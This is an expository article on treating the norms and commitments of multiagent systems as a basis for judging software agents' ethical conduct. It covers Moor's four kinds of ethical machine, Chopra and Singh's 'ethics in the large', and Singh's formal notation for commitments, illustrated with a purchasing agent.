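# Norms and Commitments as a Basis for Attributing Ethical Conduct to Software Agents

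## Software agents, norms and machine ethics: the background

On the norm-based view of machine conduct, a software agent acts ethically, at least for practical purposes, when it keeps the norms and commitments that apply to it. A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions with some independence, usually on someone's behalf. People can call its conduct ethical or unethical if they have a set of standards that binds it and a record of what it did, even if the agent has no moral theory of its own. The view grew out of research on systems of many interacting agents, and the computer scientists Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh have argued for a version of it.

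The norm-based view differs from the usual programme of machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* describes that programme as the attempt to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the ethical dilemmas they might meet, so that they act responsibly through their own ethical decision making. The book contrasts this with ethics for the people who use machines, which makes humans responsible for preventing misuse. The norm-based view judges what the machine does, as machine ethics does, but by standards that come from outside the machine, as in ethics for users.

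### A purchasing agent and its rules

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer uses a program to buy parts. The program monitors the stock of chains and brake cables, compares offers, and places orders of up to 5,000 euros without asking anyone. The company is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The program needs only modest independence to count as an agent. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) cites the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's account of an agent as something that operates without direct human intervention, responds to its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. The purchasing program does all of this when it switches supplier after a price rise, orders parts before they run out and negotiates delivery.

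The bicycle company's suppliers use selling agents, each written by a different firm with its own interests. The buying and selling agents form a multiagent system, in which several agents interact, each with its own decision procedure. Suppose they meet on an electronic marketplace with the roles of buyer, seller and operator. A buyer who accepts an offer ought to pay within thirty days of delivery, a seller must not pass one buyer's prices to another, and a buyer may return faulty goods. Each of these is a norm, a standard of what an agent in a given role ought to, may or must not do. The roles and norms together make up the marketplace's institution, which forms a sociotechnical system together with the companies, their staff and the technology. The norms attach to roles, so if the bicycle company replaces its buying agent with another vendor's, the thirty-day rule binds the replacement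 too.

The word "norm" also commonly means what people usually do. If most buyers on the marketplace pay on the fortieth day, paying late is a norm in this descriptive sense. The thirty-day rule is a prescriptive norm, and those buyers all break it. Boella and colleagues set the descriptive sense aside and take a norm to be "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". In ordinary life the two senses mix. The sociologist Jack Gibbs, whom they quote, observed in 1965 that norms involve, in varying combinations, shared views of how people ought to behave, shared expectations of how they will behave, and reactions to behaviour, such as sanctions. The difference matters in practice for software because a purchasing agent that learned when to pay from the marketplace's past payments would learn to pay late.

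The thirty-day rule is regulative, meaning that it directs conduct that could exist without it. Companies can transfer money whether or not a rule sets a deadline. Constitutive rules, which have the form "this counts as that", create the things that norms are about. For example, the marketplace might provide that a message with the company's digital signature counts as acceptance of an offer. Because of that rule, a message that would otherwise be a string of characters commits the company to a contract, and the company will owe payment once the goods arrive. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1995 that social reality is built from constitutive rules. The sociologist Göran Therborn, as summarised by Boella and colleagues, also counts as constitutive the norms that settle who belongs to a system, such as who may register as a buyer. He adds distributive norms, which allocate rewards, costs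 and risks.

Constitutive and regulative rules work together. In *Normative Systems*, Logrippo (2007) gives the example of a norm that punishes theft and definitions that specify which behaviour is theft. A dispute over whether the purchasing agent broke a norm can therefore be about a constitutive rule. If the agent's signed message arrived an hour after the offer lapsed, nobody can say whether an unpaid bill is a violation until the marketplace's rules settle whether the message counts as acceptance.

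Boella and colleagues define a normative multiagent system as one that represents its norms explicitly, lets its agents decide whether to follow them, and specifies how far the agents may change them. Under this definition, agents must be able to violate the norms. Designers can instead make a norm impossible to break, which researchers call regimentation. Under regulation, the system includes the norm explicitly and responds to breaches.

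### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew up the best-known classification of machines by their relation to ethics in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). He restated it with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and again in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, as a cash machine does when it checks the account and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, decide what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between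 principles. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent makes these judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

"Ethical" in these labels identifies a kind of machine and doesn't imply approval. Moor's examples include a personal computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam, which he calls an implicit unethical agent because the unethical behavior is built in. He allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. A machine can also be of several kinds at once. The bicycle company's program is an ethical-impact agent if its orders keep a dangerous factory in business, and it is an implicit ethical agent as well if its maker built in a block on orders from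 that factory.

Moor wanted machine ethics to aim at explicit agents, because he considered full agents too ambitious and thought that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". He thought an explicit agent would act from ethics and not merely according to it, and that the best way to assess one was to ask it for justifications and see whether they matched those of a good human decision-maker. He did not think an explicit agent needed consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it. In 2007 he called explicit ethical robots futuristic. Programs that write out reasons for a decision are now common, so anyone can run his test, though a persuasive justification may not reflect how the program reached its decision. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well it works alongside the European Union's AI Act.

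A norm-based agent fits Moor's scheme awkwardly. It may hold the marketplace's norms as data, reason about them and sometimes break them, which a cash machine never does with its withdrawal limit. But unlike Moor's explicit agents, it need not have ethical principles from which it could justify the norms or extend them to a new case.

### Conduct, accountability and moral agency

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts an offer for 400 chains, the chains arrive, and sixty days later the seller has received no money. Someone who complains that the agent behaved unethically could mean several things.

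The complaint may be that the act fell short of a standard. Checking this requires the norm, the signed acceptance, the delivery date and the payment record, but no knowledge of the program's inner workings. Or the complaint may be that somebody has to answer for the failure. Accountability means that one party is entitled to require another to explain its conduct under a norm, and the party that owes the explanation need not be the one that acted. Here it might be the company, the developer who wrote the payment routine, or an employee who changed a setting. Finally, the speaker may mean that the agent itself did wrong, as a person can. That presupposes that the program is a moral agent, a being whose acts can be right or wrong as its own, and philosophers disagree about what this requires.

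Ordinary cases show that these questions can have different answers. A three-year-old who walks out of a shop with a chocolate bar has taken something without paying, and the parents have to put it right, but few people would say the child did something morally wrong. If a bookkeeper falls ill and a bill is not paid on time, the employer owes the seller an explanation, and the bookkeeper, though a moral agent, may be blameless.

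Moor suggests that if a robot is not a full ethical agent, people could still hold it causally responsible for what it does, and then repair it. Brey (2014) rejects the claim that artefacts are moral agents because it obscures important differences between them and human beings. He instead attributes moral roles to them as parts of larger social and material arrangements, and calls the study of those arrangements structural ethics.

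The norm-based view is best suited to judging whether an act met a standard, and its supporters build an account of accountability on that judgment. If they are right, we can judge acts and assign accountability without first deciding whether a program can be a moral agent. A critic can reply that judging conduct this way establishes only whether it complied with a norm, and that calling conduct "ethical" implies something more.

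### Early work, 1992 to 1998

The problem of governing programs by shared rules first arose as a practical one. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz addressed it in a preliminary report, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992), and more fully in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). One of their examples was a project to populate a planned building at Stanford with 100 or so mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. No single programmer could be expected to control all the robots, or to rewrite every program whenever a robot joined. The opposite policy was to let everyone program freely and have the robots negotiate whenever two were about to collide, or appeal to a central controller. Under that policy, the robots risked having to negotiate at every step, or the controller risked being flooded with requests.

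Their answer was a social law, a restriction that designers fix in advance and every programmer obeys. They credited the idea to earlier work, including a paper by Moses and Tennenholtz. If each robot keeps to the right of the path, for example, head-on collisions cannot happen and nobody needs to negotiate. Each programmer gives up some freedom and gains some certainty about what the other robots will do.

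Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out this trade-off for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Their simplest traffic law, for robots that cannot sense one another, sends all of them around a single circuit that passes through every point. This prevents collisions, and the number of steps a robot needs to reach any target grows at most with *n*². On a 100 by 100 grid, however, a robot whose new target is the point it has just left must make 9,999 moves. A more elaborate law, for robots that can detect others one step away, lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. It lets robots plan routes close to the best possible. Deriving useful laws automatically is NP-complete in the general model, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Galimullin and Kuijer's *Synthesizing Social Laws with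 ATL Conditions* shows that the problem remains NP-complete when a law can use a much richer logical language to say when an action is allowed.

The guarantee against collisions holds, as Shoham and Tennenholtz put it, "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that this assumption is weak, because some laws might be irrational for agents built by different designers. The selling agents on the bicycle company's marketplace are in this position, since each works for a firm that could profit from breaking a rule. A traffic law also has little moral content by itself. Keeping right is no better than keeping left, and an agent is at fault only if it ignores the side everyone else has adopted.

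Researchers who came to computing from law and logic took it for granted that people break rules. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995, first version 1992), Jones and Sergot used the library regulations at Imperial College as their example. They argued that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, becomes necessary as soon as one has to make explicit the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. A specification in which every borrower returns every book on time cannot represent an overdue book or the fine for it. In a 1993 preface quoted by Boella and colleagues, John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained more generally that designers often just excluded illegal behaviour from their specifications, although it is very important to be able to say what should happen if it occurs.

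In the same year, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot stated the idea most broadly, and Logrippo reproduces their statement. They describe law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation as normative systems, which are sets of interacting agents whose behaviour "can usefully be regarded as governed by norms". The agents may be people, groups of people, computer systems, or people and computers together. This claim is about what makes a good description, and it does not require a computer to understand the norms that describe its behaviour.

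Logrippo accepts most of the statement but points out that a forbidden act can still happen in law, whereas in computing practice, calling a behaviour forbidden usually just means that it will not happen. For example, a firewall discards a forbidden packet of data.

In 1998 Huhns and Singh published *Agent Jurisprudence*, a short magazine column for developers of web agents. They wrote that traditional computing dealt with the causes and effects of actions, but that developers of agents also need to distinguish right from wrong and legal from illegal, and might want their agents to do so too. Their reason was that agents represent humans in contracts, and humans have to be able to trust them. They took their vocabulary from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who had replaced loose talk of "rights" with exact relations between two parties. If Alice has done work for Bob, she has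 a claim to payment and he has a duty to pay her; the claim and the duty are the same relation, described from each party's side. A power is the ability to change such relations, as when Bob, who owns some files, grants Alice the privilege of reading them. Applied to a buying agent, the scheme yields the rule that an agent that offers to buy a product must pay the amount it offered unless the seller releases it from the duty.

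Huhns and Singh knew of no working system on the web that used Hohfeld's concepts. They addressed only the legal half of their demand, which they considered simpler, and left "the greater problems of ethics to a later column".

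## The proposal that a system's norms serve as its agents' ethics

*Philosophical Agents* (Rose and Huhns, 2001) proposed building ethical principles into each agent, three years after Huhns had left the problems of ethics for a later column. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) instead proposed treating the norms of the system in which agents act as that system's ethics "for all practical purposes".

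### Principles inside the agent

Rose and Huhns had long space missions in mind. Software on a distant probe must decide for itself when its link to other agents is noisy or slow, and engineers cannot prove a large networked system correct in advance, as they can a small one. Rose and Huhns thought people could still trust such agents if the agents followed ethical principles that people understood and accepted. They adapted Asimov's laws of robotics into seven principles, each of which gives way to those above it:

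1. Do not harm the mission, by action or inaction.
2. Do not harm the participants in the mission.
3. Do not harm yourself.
4. Make rational progress toward the mission's goals.
5. Follow established conventions.
6. Make rational progress toward your own goals.
7. Operate efficiently.

Conventions come fifth. Rose and Huhns mention the convention that the most senior agent takes over when a team's leader fails. An agent with these principles would have to ignore that convention if it calculated that the senior agent would endanger the mission. Rose and Huhns's design for the agent's software follows the same order, with philosophical principles in the top layer and societal norms beneath them.

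This lets the agent depart from a bad convention, but it must then work out for itself what would harm the mission, and other agents cannot easily predict its answer. Rose and Huhns also claimed that agents obeying the principles could not fall into deadlock, where each waits for another to move, because deadlock would violate the sixth principle. That does not follow, because a duty to make progress does not determine which of two waiting agents should go first, whereas a convention would. Rose and Huhns observed that all the ethical approaches they had described were "single-agent in orientation", and they suggested studying an explicitly multiagent ethics.

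Later researchers made the single-agent approach more exact. Chopra and Singh cite *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), by Louise Dennis and colleagues, which provides a language for stating and ranking ethical requirements and techniques for verifying that an agent always selects the most ethical plan. Because the verification relies on this ranking, a verified agent will still make bad choices if the designers rank the requirements badly.

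### The argument for looking to the system

Chopra and Singh call the decision making of individual agents "ethics in the small" and consider it too narrow a subject. They do not number their premises, but their case for "ethics in the large" has these steps:

1. Ethical theories disagree, and centuries of moral philosophy have not settled which is right.
2. An agent with limited computing power cannot apply most of them.
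3. A system's norms are public, and others can check whether an agent has kept them.
4. An agent that takes a role in the system needs the norms of that role in order to act.
5. So the norms are, for all practical purposes, the ethics that should guide it.

Chopra and Singh illustrate disagreement between ethical theories by citing the economist Amartya Sen, who shows that utilitarianism, egalitarianism and libertarianism are not mutually compatible. They do not think opinion surveys can resolve this disagreement. Researchers have asked the public about versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must either let five people die or save them by killing one, and Chopra and Singh call such studies "little more than parlor games".

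They ask how anyone could have the computing power to work out all the consequences of an action. They find a simple maxim no more workable. Their example, which they attribute to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that any action is permitted if it causes no harm to humans. They object that it is unclear what counts as harm or how a program would calculate it.

Norms are supposed to avoid both difficulties. Relationships between agents arise from what the agents publicly communicate, regardless of what they believe or intend, so outsiders can know about these relationships. Whether outsiders can also check compliance depends on how well people write the norms. Chopra and Singh ask for norms that are clear "or even objectively evaluable", a standard that not every rulebook will meet. To illustrate the importance of roles, they point out that driving schools train pupils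 to keep their hands on the wheel and stay off the phone, and never instruct them in grand ethical dilemmas.

When Chopra and Singh write that a system's norms are "its ethics for all practical purposes", "its" refers to the system rather than its agents. They discuss agents separately, saying they have narrowed ethical decision making by agents to "prima facie acting in a norm-compliant manner". *Prima facie* means at first sight, and a first judgment can change once the agent or its principal has explained what happened.

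### Norms for driverless cars

The proposal's main illustration is an imagined transport system of driverless vehicles. Its stakeholders include owners, passengers, the public, road authorities, insurers, manufacturers, garages and regulators. They want comfort and well-being, privacy, economic sustainability, undamaged property and fast travel. They deliberate and agree on norms.

| Value | Norms |
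|---|---|
| Well-being | The owner authorises the manufacturer to install software updates that improve safety and performance. The manufacturer commits to the owner to apply all mandated updates. The regulator has the power to mandate them. |
| Speed and safety | Road authorities commit to the owner to provide current information about directions and road conditions. They commit to everyone else to maintain roads and information systems to the required standard. |
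| Safety of people and property | The regulator prohibits the owner from operating a vehicle without a roadworthiness certificate. The manufacturer commits to the regulator to install a device that safely disables a car after more than an hour of uncertified operation. The owner has the power to override the device by declaring an emergency. |
| Privacy | The owner authorises the manufacturer to record operational information. The manufacturer must not share it with third parties without consent. |
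| Safety | The regulator commits to the public to monitor, investigate and document incidents. |

The certificate rule combines regulation with regimentation. An owner whose certificate has lapsed can still drive, but breaks a norm by doing so. After an hour the device prevents the owner from driving, though the emergency power lets the owner override it. That power covers only the device, so the norms leave it unclear whether an owner rushing someone to hospital still violates the prohibition. A court or regulator would have to decide, or the stakeholders would have to amend the rule.

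These norms place every duty on an owner, a manufacturer, an authority or a regulator, and none on the car, which fits Chopra and Singh's view that software represents people and organisations. They don't specify when the car should brake for a pedestrian. The manufacturer would supply that instruction, because safety bodies expect it to design the control algorithms to their standards. So "the norms of the system" must include a large body of technical standards to cover even something as basic as braking, and somebody has to translate those standards into code.

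Chopra and Singh also say that values do not determine norms. In one case they give, a manufacturer monitors what passengers talk about in the car and uses it to target advertisements. This violates none of the specified norms, but Chopra and Singh regard it as in tension with the passengers' privacy.

### Valjean's theft

In Victor Hugo's novel *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Chopra and Singh ask the reader to accept that stealing and letting the family starve are both unethical, so whatever Valjean does will be wrong. They therefore decline to judge his actions and instead fault the French society of the novel for putting him in that position.

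This is sensible. If a society forces people to choose between stealing and going hungry, convicting thieves won't end the theft; only changing the society's arrangements will. Likewise, if two rules in a software marketplace regularly conflict, replacing the agents that break one of them will achieve little.

But the Valjean example relies on a standard that may lie outside his society's norms. If his society held that a man must feed his kin, its norms conflicted and he could not satisfy them all. If it simply forbade theft and had no rule about hungry relatives, he could have complied with every norm by letting the children starve, and the judgment that this would have been wrong comes from outside those norms. In later slides, *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems* (2019), Singh distinguishes dilemmas in which norms conflict from those in which a norm conflicts with a value, though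 he doesn't say which kind Valjean faced.

Blaming the society also doesn't tell Valjean what to do. Suppose the bicycle company's marketplace has both its thirty-day rule and a rule against buyers overdrawing their accounts, and on day thirty the company's account is empty. The company can complain to the operator about the rules, but its purchasing agent still has to pay late or overdraw, and it needs some way to choose.

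### "Avoiding" and "tackling" the hard problems

In the abstract of their accepted manuscript, Chopra and Singh wrote that focusing on sociotechnical systems "avoids the difficult problems of ethics". In the published abstract, they changed this to "provides a basis for tackling" them. They gave the same reason in both versions, that norms provide an operational basis for an agent's decisions.

These claims differ in strength. If the aim is to avoid the hard problems, the approach succeeds when agents behave acceptably in ordinary cases, and the objection that it can't resolve Valjean's quandary is irrelevant. If the aim is to tackle them, the objection is fair, and Chopra and Singh need to explain how the approach makes such problems easier to solve.

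The reason they give fits the manuscript's wording better than the published wording. A purchasing agent can follow the thirty-day rule without anyone having decided between Kant and utilitarianism, and its doing so brings nobody closer to deciding. To support the published wording, they need their account of governance, the process by which stakeholders compare a system's results with their values and revise its norms. Two smaller changes also put more emphasis on values and governance. The manuscript asks whether a system's design satisfies its stakeholders' "requirements", where the published paper has "values", and the published conclusion adds that effective governance is fundamental to ethical systems. People working on governance must still have the same arguments about fairness and harm, although they have them together and in advance, which may well be an improvement.

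Singh's slides from the following year are closer to the manuscript. In them, he borrows the phrase "political not metaphysical", which the philosopher John Rawls used to describe his own theory of justice, and says that norms implement the political side and sidestep "some of" the metaphysical.

### Three readings of the proposal

The phrase "for all practical purposes" leaves room for at least three positions.

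- **An engineering policy:** developers should build agents to follow the system's norms, and should put their effort into improving those norms instead of programming a moral theory into each agent.
- **A rule for describing conduct:** people should call an agent's act ethical, relative to a given system, when it keeps that system's norms.
- **The strong reading:** the agent has no other ethics, so nothing except the norms could make its conduct right or wrong.

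Chopra and Singh do not state the strong reading, and it does not appear in Singh's later slides. It is best treated as a position that the phrase suggests but that no one is known to hold. Part of its appeal comes from an ambiguity in saying that an agent has no other ethics. A developer can easily build a purchasing agent that contains the marketplace's norms and no other ethical principles, but other standards may still apply to what the agent does.

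Disagreement among ethical theories supports the engineering policy, since a developer who programs in one theory imposes it on everyone who deals with the agent. This disagreement does little to support the strong reading. People who disagree about theory can still agree that nobody should buy parts from a factory that locks its workers in, whether or not the marketplace has a rule about it. The same disagreement also arises when people write the norms, a process that Chopra and Singh expect to take considerable argument as stakeholders try to advance their own agendas.

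The premise about computing power is overstated if it means that programs cannot use ethical theories at all. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon reports that others have implemented numerous agents using consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, or deontological ones, which judge them by duties. Programs cannot compute every consequence of an act, but neither can people. The practical constraint can also support a different proposal. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) accepts that any moral theory for artificial agents must be implementable, and considers developing a new theory exclusively for them. Others may still judge an agent's conduct by standards that the agent cannot itself compute.

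The strongest support for the rule about describing conduct is that norms are public and checkable, but how checkable they are depends on how broadly they are defined. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), which models agents in the same kind of system, counts both legal constructs and ordinary social norms as norms. Under this broad definition, the norms of the road might include stopping to help an injured cyclist, and they come much closer to what people mean by ethics. But unwritten expectations are harder to check and easier to dispute. If the system includes only what an auditor can verify, its norms will be clear but leave out much that matters morally.

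Chopra and Singh write that a system's norms become "a primary focus" of attention for whoever takes a role in it, which leaves room for other norms. The driving-school example depends on these other norms. Pupils already know before their first lesson that they shouldn't run people over, whereas a program starts with whatever its developers supplied.

Other statements by the same authors are inconsistent with the strong reading. They write that whether an agent's actions are ethical depends on whether the system is ethical, and they judge the system by how well its outcomes match a set of values. In *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh separates the two judgments, assessing compliance relative to the system and the system relative to its principals' values. A survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), states the idea conditionally. If someone can show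 that a set of norms is ethical, both individually and together, then agents that follow them can be expected to behave ethically. Showing this requires a standard other than the norms themselves.

Singh later also put some ethical reasoning inside the agent. In an example from his 2019 slides, Frank has committed to his mother, Grace, to share his location, but he is visiting his aunt Hope, who prefers privacy. A method called Yumbo estimates how well each sharing policy serves the pleasure, privacy, recognition and safety of Frank and Hope. For each policy, it adds up the weighted shortfalls from the best available result and separately records the largest single shortfall. In the worked example, Hope's privacy has three times the weight of anything else.

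| Policy | Total shortfall | Largest shortfall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Share with common friends | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Share only with Grace | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The combined score is the average of the measures after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Frank's agent chooses the option with the lowest score, which is to share his location only with Grace. This choice keeps his commitment to her, although the calculation contains no term for it. A designer who thought an agent could have no ethics beyond norms would have no reason to build this calculation.

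The premises therefore support the engineering policy. They also support describing an agent's conduct as ethical when it follows the system's norms, provided that the speaker names the system and treats the judgement as open to revision.

### Related proposals

Singh and others soon gave values a larger role. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) set out a research agenda in which both systems and agents have an "ethical posture". A system's posture guides how its designers treat the stakeholders' preferences. For example, an egalitarian posture minimises the disparity between stakeholders, and a utilitarian one maximises their total welfare. An agent's posture is how it responds to the preferences of the people its actions affect. The two can differ, as when someone with little regard for others' privacy joins a system designed to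 protect it.

Chopra and Singh note that an agent may "correctly follow an unethical directive" from its principal, and they want the system to have social and technical controls for such cases. Their scheme also brings back the disagreement they hoped to avoid, because someone must still choose between an egalitarian and a utilitarian system, and that choice affects every agent in it.

Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, focus on where people and programs interact. They use the term "online institution" for a system that supports interaction, sets the rules for it, and keeps a record of the current state of affairs that all active participants can consult. Their design pattern separates three views of an online institution: the relevant part of the social world, the institution's rules, and the technology that carries them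 out. If an Uber customer reports that a pick-up is not happening, the report is an event in the world. The rules determine whether it counts, and the software either ignores it because a driver is about to arrive or tells the customer that another car is coming.

Noriega and colleagues describe three ways to build a value into such an institution. Designers can hard-wire it, which is called regimentation. They can write it into an explicit policy, the option closest to Chopra and Singh's norms. Or they can give participants information and arguments that may change their decisions. The online game *League of Legends* has tried several remedies for abusive play. At first, selected players judged complaints as a jury. An automated system of sanctions then replaced the jury and was criticized for its lack of transparency. Later, the game let teammates reward one another for good conduct. Even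 after these changes, the company was still criticized for deciding alone what counts as a transgression. The same criticism applies to any norm-based system in which one party writes the rules, because Chopra and Singh's argument assumes that the stakeholders deliberate.

Brey's structural ethics has the widest scope. He uses the term "moral factor" for anything in a network of people and things that helps to determine a moral outcome. A speed bump and a traffic controller are both intentional factors in safe driving, and a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one. To evaluate how well a surveillance camera system protects privacy, he would examine the hardware and software, the operators' behaviour, the protocols they work under, and who can enter the room where the images are kept. Norms, in the form of protocols, are one of several factors. Someone applying this method to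 the bicycle company's late payment would examine the thirty-day rule, the payment software, and perhaps an accounts office with too few staff to notice a failed transfer.

Brey intends structural ethics to complement individual ethics. Its main purpose is to help people redesign arrangements that produce bad results, whereas individual ethics appeals to people who can deliberate and change their minds. When several people and devices cause harm together, his analysis would trace what each contributed and assign responsibility only to the people.

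## Commitments: how a promise between agents is represented

The norm-based view judges an agent partly by whether it keeps its commitments, so it needs a notation that fixes who owes what to whom. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as a relation with four places:

C(x, y, G, p)

The debtor x owes it to the creditor y that the condition p will hold. The context group G is the organisation or society in which the commitment exists. Suppose the bicycle company owes a seller 1,200 dollars for an order on the electronic marketplace. Then x is the company, y is the seller, G is the marketplace, and p is the condition that the seller has received 1,200 dollars. The company acts through its purchasing agent. Whether the program could be the debtor is a separate question.

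Singh called p the discharge condition. He used a condition rather than an action, so the company may pay by transfer, by card or through a bank, as long as the money arrives. He also wanted people to check the condition against the world rather than anyone's state of mind, unless the condition itself refers to one. For example, a promise to make the sky green and a promise to make it appear green to the creditor are different commitments, and only the second depends on what the creditor sees. The group supplies the norms that apply to the commitment and serves as the "court of appeals" if the parties disagree. In Singh's scheme, the group is also an agent, so it can owe things and be owed them.

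A commitment in this sense is not a mental state. Cristiano Castelfranchi's 1995 account, which Singh discusses, required the creditor to have the condition as a goal and both parties to know this. Singh considered that too strong. If he offers a student a research assistantship, he is committed as soon as he posts the letter, even though she hasn't read it and may decline. If the letter is lost, he can escape the commitment, but only because neither she nor the group knows of it.

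### Conditional commitments and their states

Most promises in trade depend on something the other side does. In a later notation, which Singh (2025), in *Norms and Organizations*, teaches to his students, a commitment has an antecedent (the "if" part) and a consequent (what the debtor then owes):

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The context group is still part of the model but drops out of the formula. Putting a plain "if … then" sentence into the old discharge condition would not have the same effect. In ordinary logic, "if the goods arrive, the buyer pays" is true whenever the goods fail to arrive, so a failed delivery would count as the buyer keeping its promise. The later form separates the two outcomes by giving each commitment a state:

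- **Created:** the commitment is in force, but the antecedent is not yet true.
- **Detached:** the antecedent has come true, and the debtor owes the consequent unconditionally.
- **Discharged:** the consequent has come true.
- **Expired:** the antecedent can no longer come true.
- **Violated:** the antecedent came true, but the consequent no longer can.

Agents move a commitment between these states by exchanging messages. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) explains that designers define each message by its effect on commitments, regardless of the sender's private reasoning. In its example, a physician is committed to giving a patient the available slots if the patient requests an appointment. The patient's request detaches that commitment even if the physician's software had no plan to answer.

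### Six operations

Singh listed six operations on commitments in 1999. In *Social Abstractions for Information Agents*, Singh and Huhns give the same list and are more explicit about who performs some of the operations.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into force | The debtor, often by taking on a role or following a policy |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | The debtor, by bringing about the condition |
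| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, within the group's policies |
| Release | Lets the debtor off | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Puts another agent in the debtor's place | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Puts another agent in the creditor's place | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

An agent can perform most of these operations by sending the right message. It usually can't discharge a commitment that way, because announcing a payment doesn't make the payment. A would-be creditor also can't commit another agent by sending a message. Singh's slides comment "Delusional!" on an example in which a creditor's agent announces that another agent owes it something.

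Cancel and release both end a commitment before the debtor has done what it promised, but the difference matters when judging conduct. A buyer that doesn't pay after the seller has released it from the commitment has done nothing wrong, whereas a buyer that cancels may have broken a rule of the marketplace.

### A purchase, message by message

On Monday the bicycle company's agent orders 100 saddles. It commits the company to pay 1,200 dollars if they arrive by Friday, with payment due within thirty days of delivery, as the marketplace requires. In the conditional notation:

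C(buyer, seller, 100 saddles arrive by Friday, buyer pays 1,200 dollars within thirty days of delivery)

| Case | Message or event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Timely delivery | Monday: the buyer's agent sends the order | Created |
| | Thursday: the saddles arrive and the buyer's agent confirms receipt | Detached |
| | Twenty days later: the buyer's agent pays | Discharged |
| Late delivery | Monday: the buyer's agent sends the order | Created |
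| | Friday ends without a delivery | Expired |
| | Saturday: the saddles arrive | Still expired |
| Cancellation | Monday: the buyer's agent sends the order | Created |
| | Tuesday: the buyer's agent sends a cancellation | Cancelled |
| Delegation | Monday: the buyer's agent sends the order | Created, with the buyer as debtor |
| | Tuesday: the bank agrees to take over the debt | Created, with the bank as debtor |
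| | Thursday: the saddles arrive and the buyer's agent confirms receipt | Detached; the bank owes 1,200 dollars |
| | The bank pays the seller | Discharged |

In the first case, the commitment becomes violated if thirty days pass without payment. Violation is a final state, so any duty to pay late or add interest has to come from another norm.

The buyer owes nothing for saddles that arrive on Saturday. It can send them back or make a new commitment, perhaps at a lower price. Neither agent has broken the original commitment, because the seller isn't its debtor. To owe delivery, the seller must make a separate commitment, for instance to deliver by Friday if the buyer places an order. Early payment is therefore risky for the buyer. If it pays on Wednesday, it discharges its commitment at once, but the seller can keep both the money and the saddles unless it has made a promise in return.

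If 60 saddles arrive on Thursday, the antecedent shrinks to the arrival of the other 40 by Friday. If those arrive on Saturday, the commitment has already expired, and it does not require the buyer to pay for the 60 delivered on time. The parties would need another rule for returning those saddles or paying for them pro rata.

The seller may already have packed the goods when the buyer cancels. Whether the buyer is allowed to cancel depends on the marketplace. The rule Huhns and Singh proposed for buying agents would forbid the buyer from canceling without a release from the seller.

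In Singh's 1999 scheme, delegation doesn't require the seller's consent. A seller would probably welcome a bank as the new debtor but object to a company with no assets, so a marketplace has to add a policy to let sellers refuse a debtor.

### Policies on commitments

A policy is a conditional rule about operations on commitments. Singh and Huhns give this one, rewritten here in the 1999 order of terms:

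cancel(x, C(x, y, G, p)) ⇒ create(x, C(x, y, G, q))

One cancellation policy allows x to cancel its commitment to p provided that x commits to q instead. For example, the buyer of the saddles could withdraw by committing to pay the seller a 100-dollar fee. Policies range from forbidding cancellation to allowing the debtor to cancel at will. An intermediate policy might let an agent cancel one commitment only if it also cancels a related one.

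Singh's slides include a contract from 2003 in which a university juggling club agreed to perform at a dinner in Canterbury for 160 pounds, 90 of which covered insurance. If the club cancelled, it would refund everything. If the customer cancelled with at least 24 hours' notice, the club would keep 90 pounds and return the rest. The contract has no clause for a customer who cancels with less notice, and a program enforcing the contract would need one.

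Policies can also deal with broken commitments. In another example from the slides, a seller commits to ship an item within four days of a buyer's acceptance and payment. If the seller violates this commitment, a second one takes effect and requires a full refund within nine days. Two buyers pay on 2 June. The seller ships figs to one of them on 3 June but never ships the other's pears, so on 7 June the system lists the pear commitment as violated, and the seller owes a refund. The designer writes each commitment in a few lines of a language called Cupid, and software generates database queries from them. The query that finds violations of the first commitment is 413 lines long, so Singh doesn't expect people to write such queries by hand.

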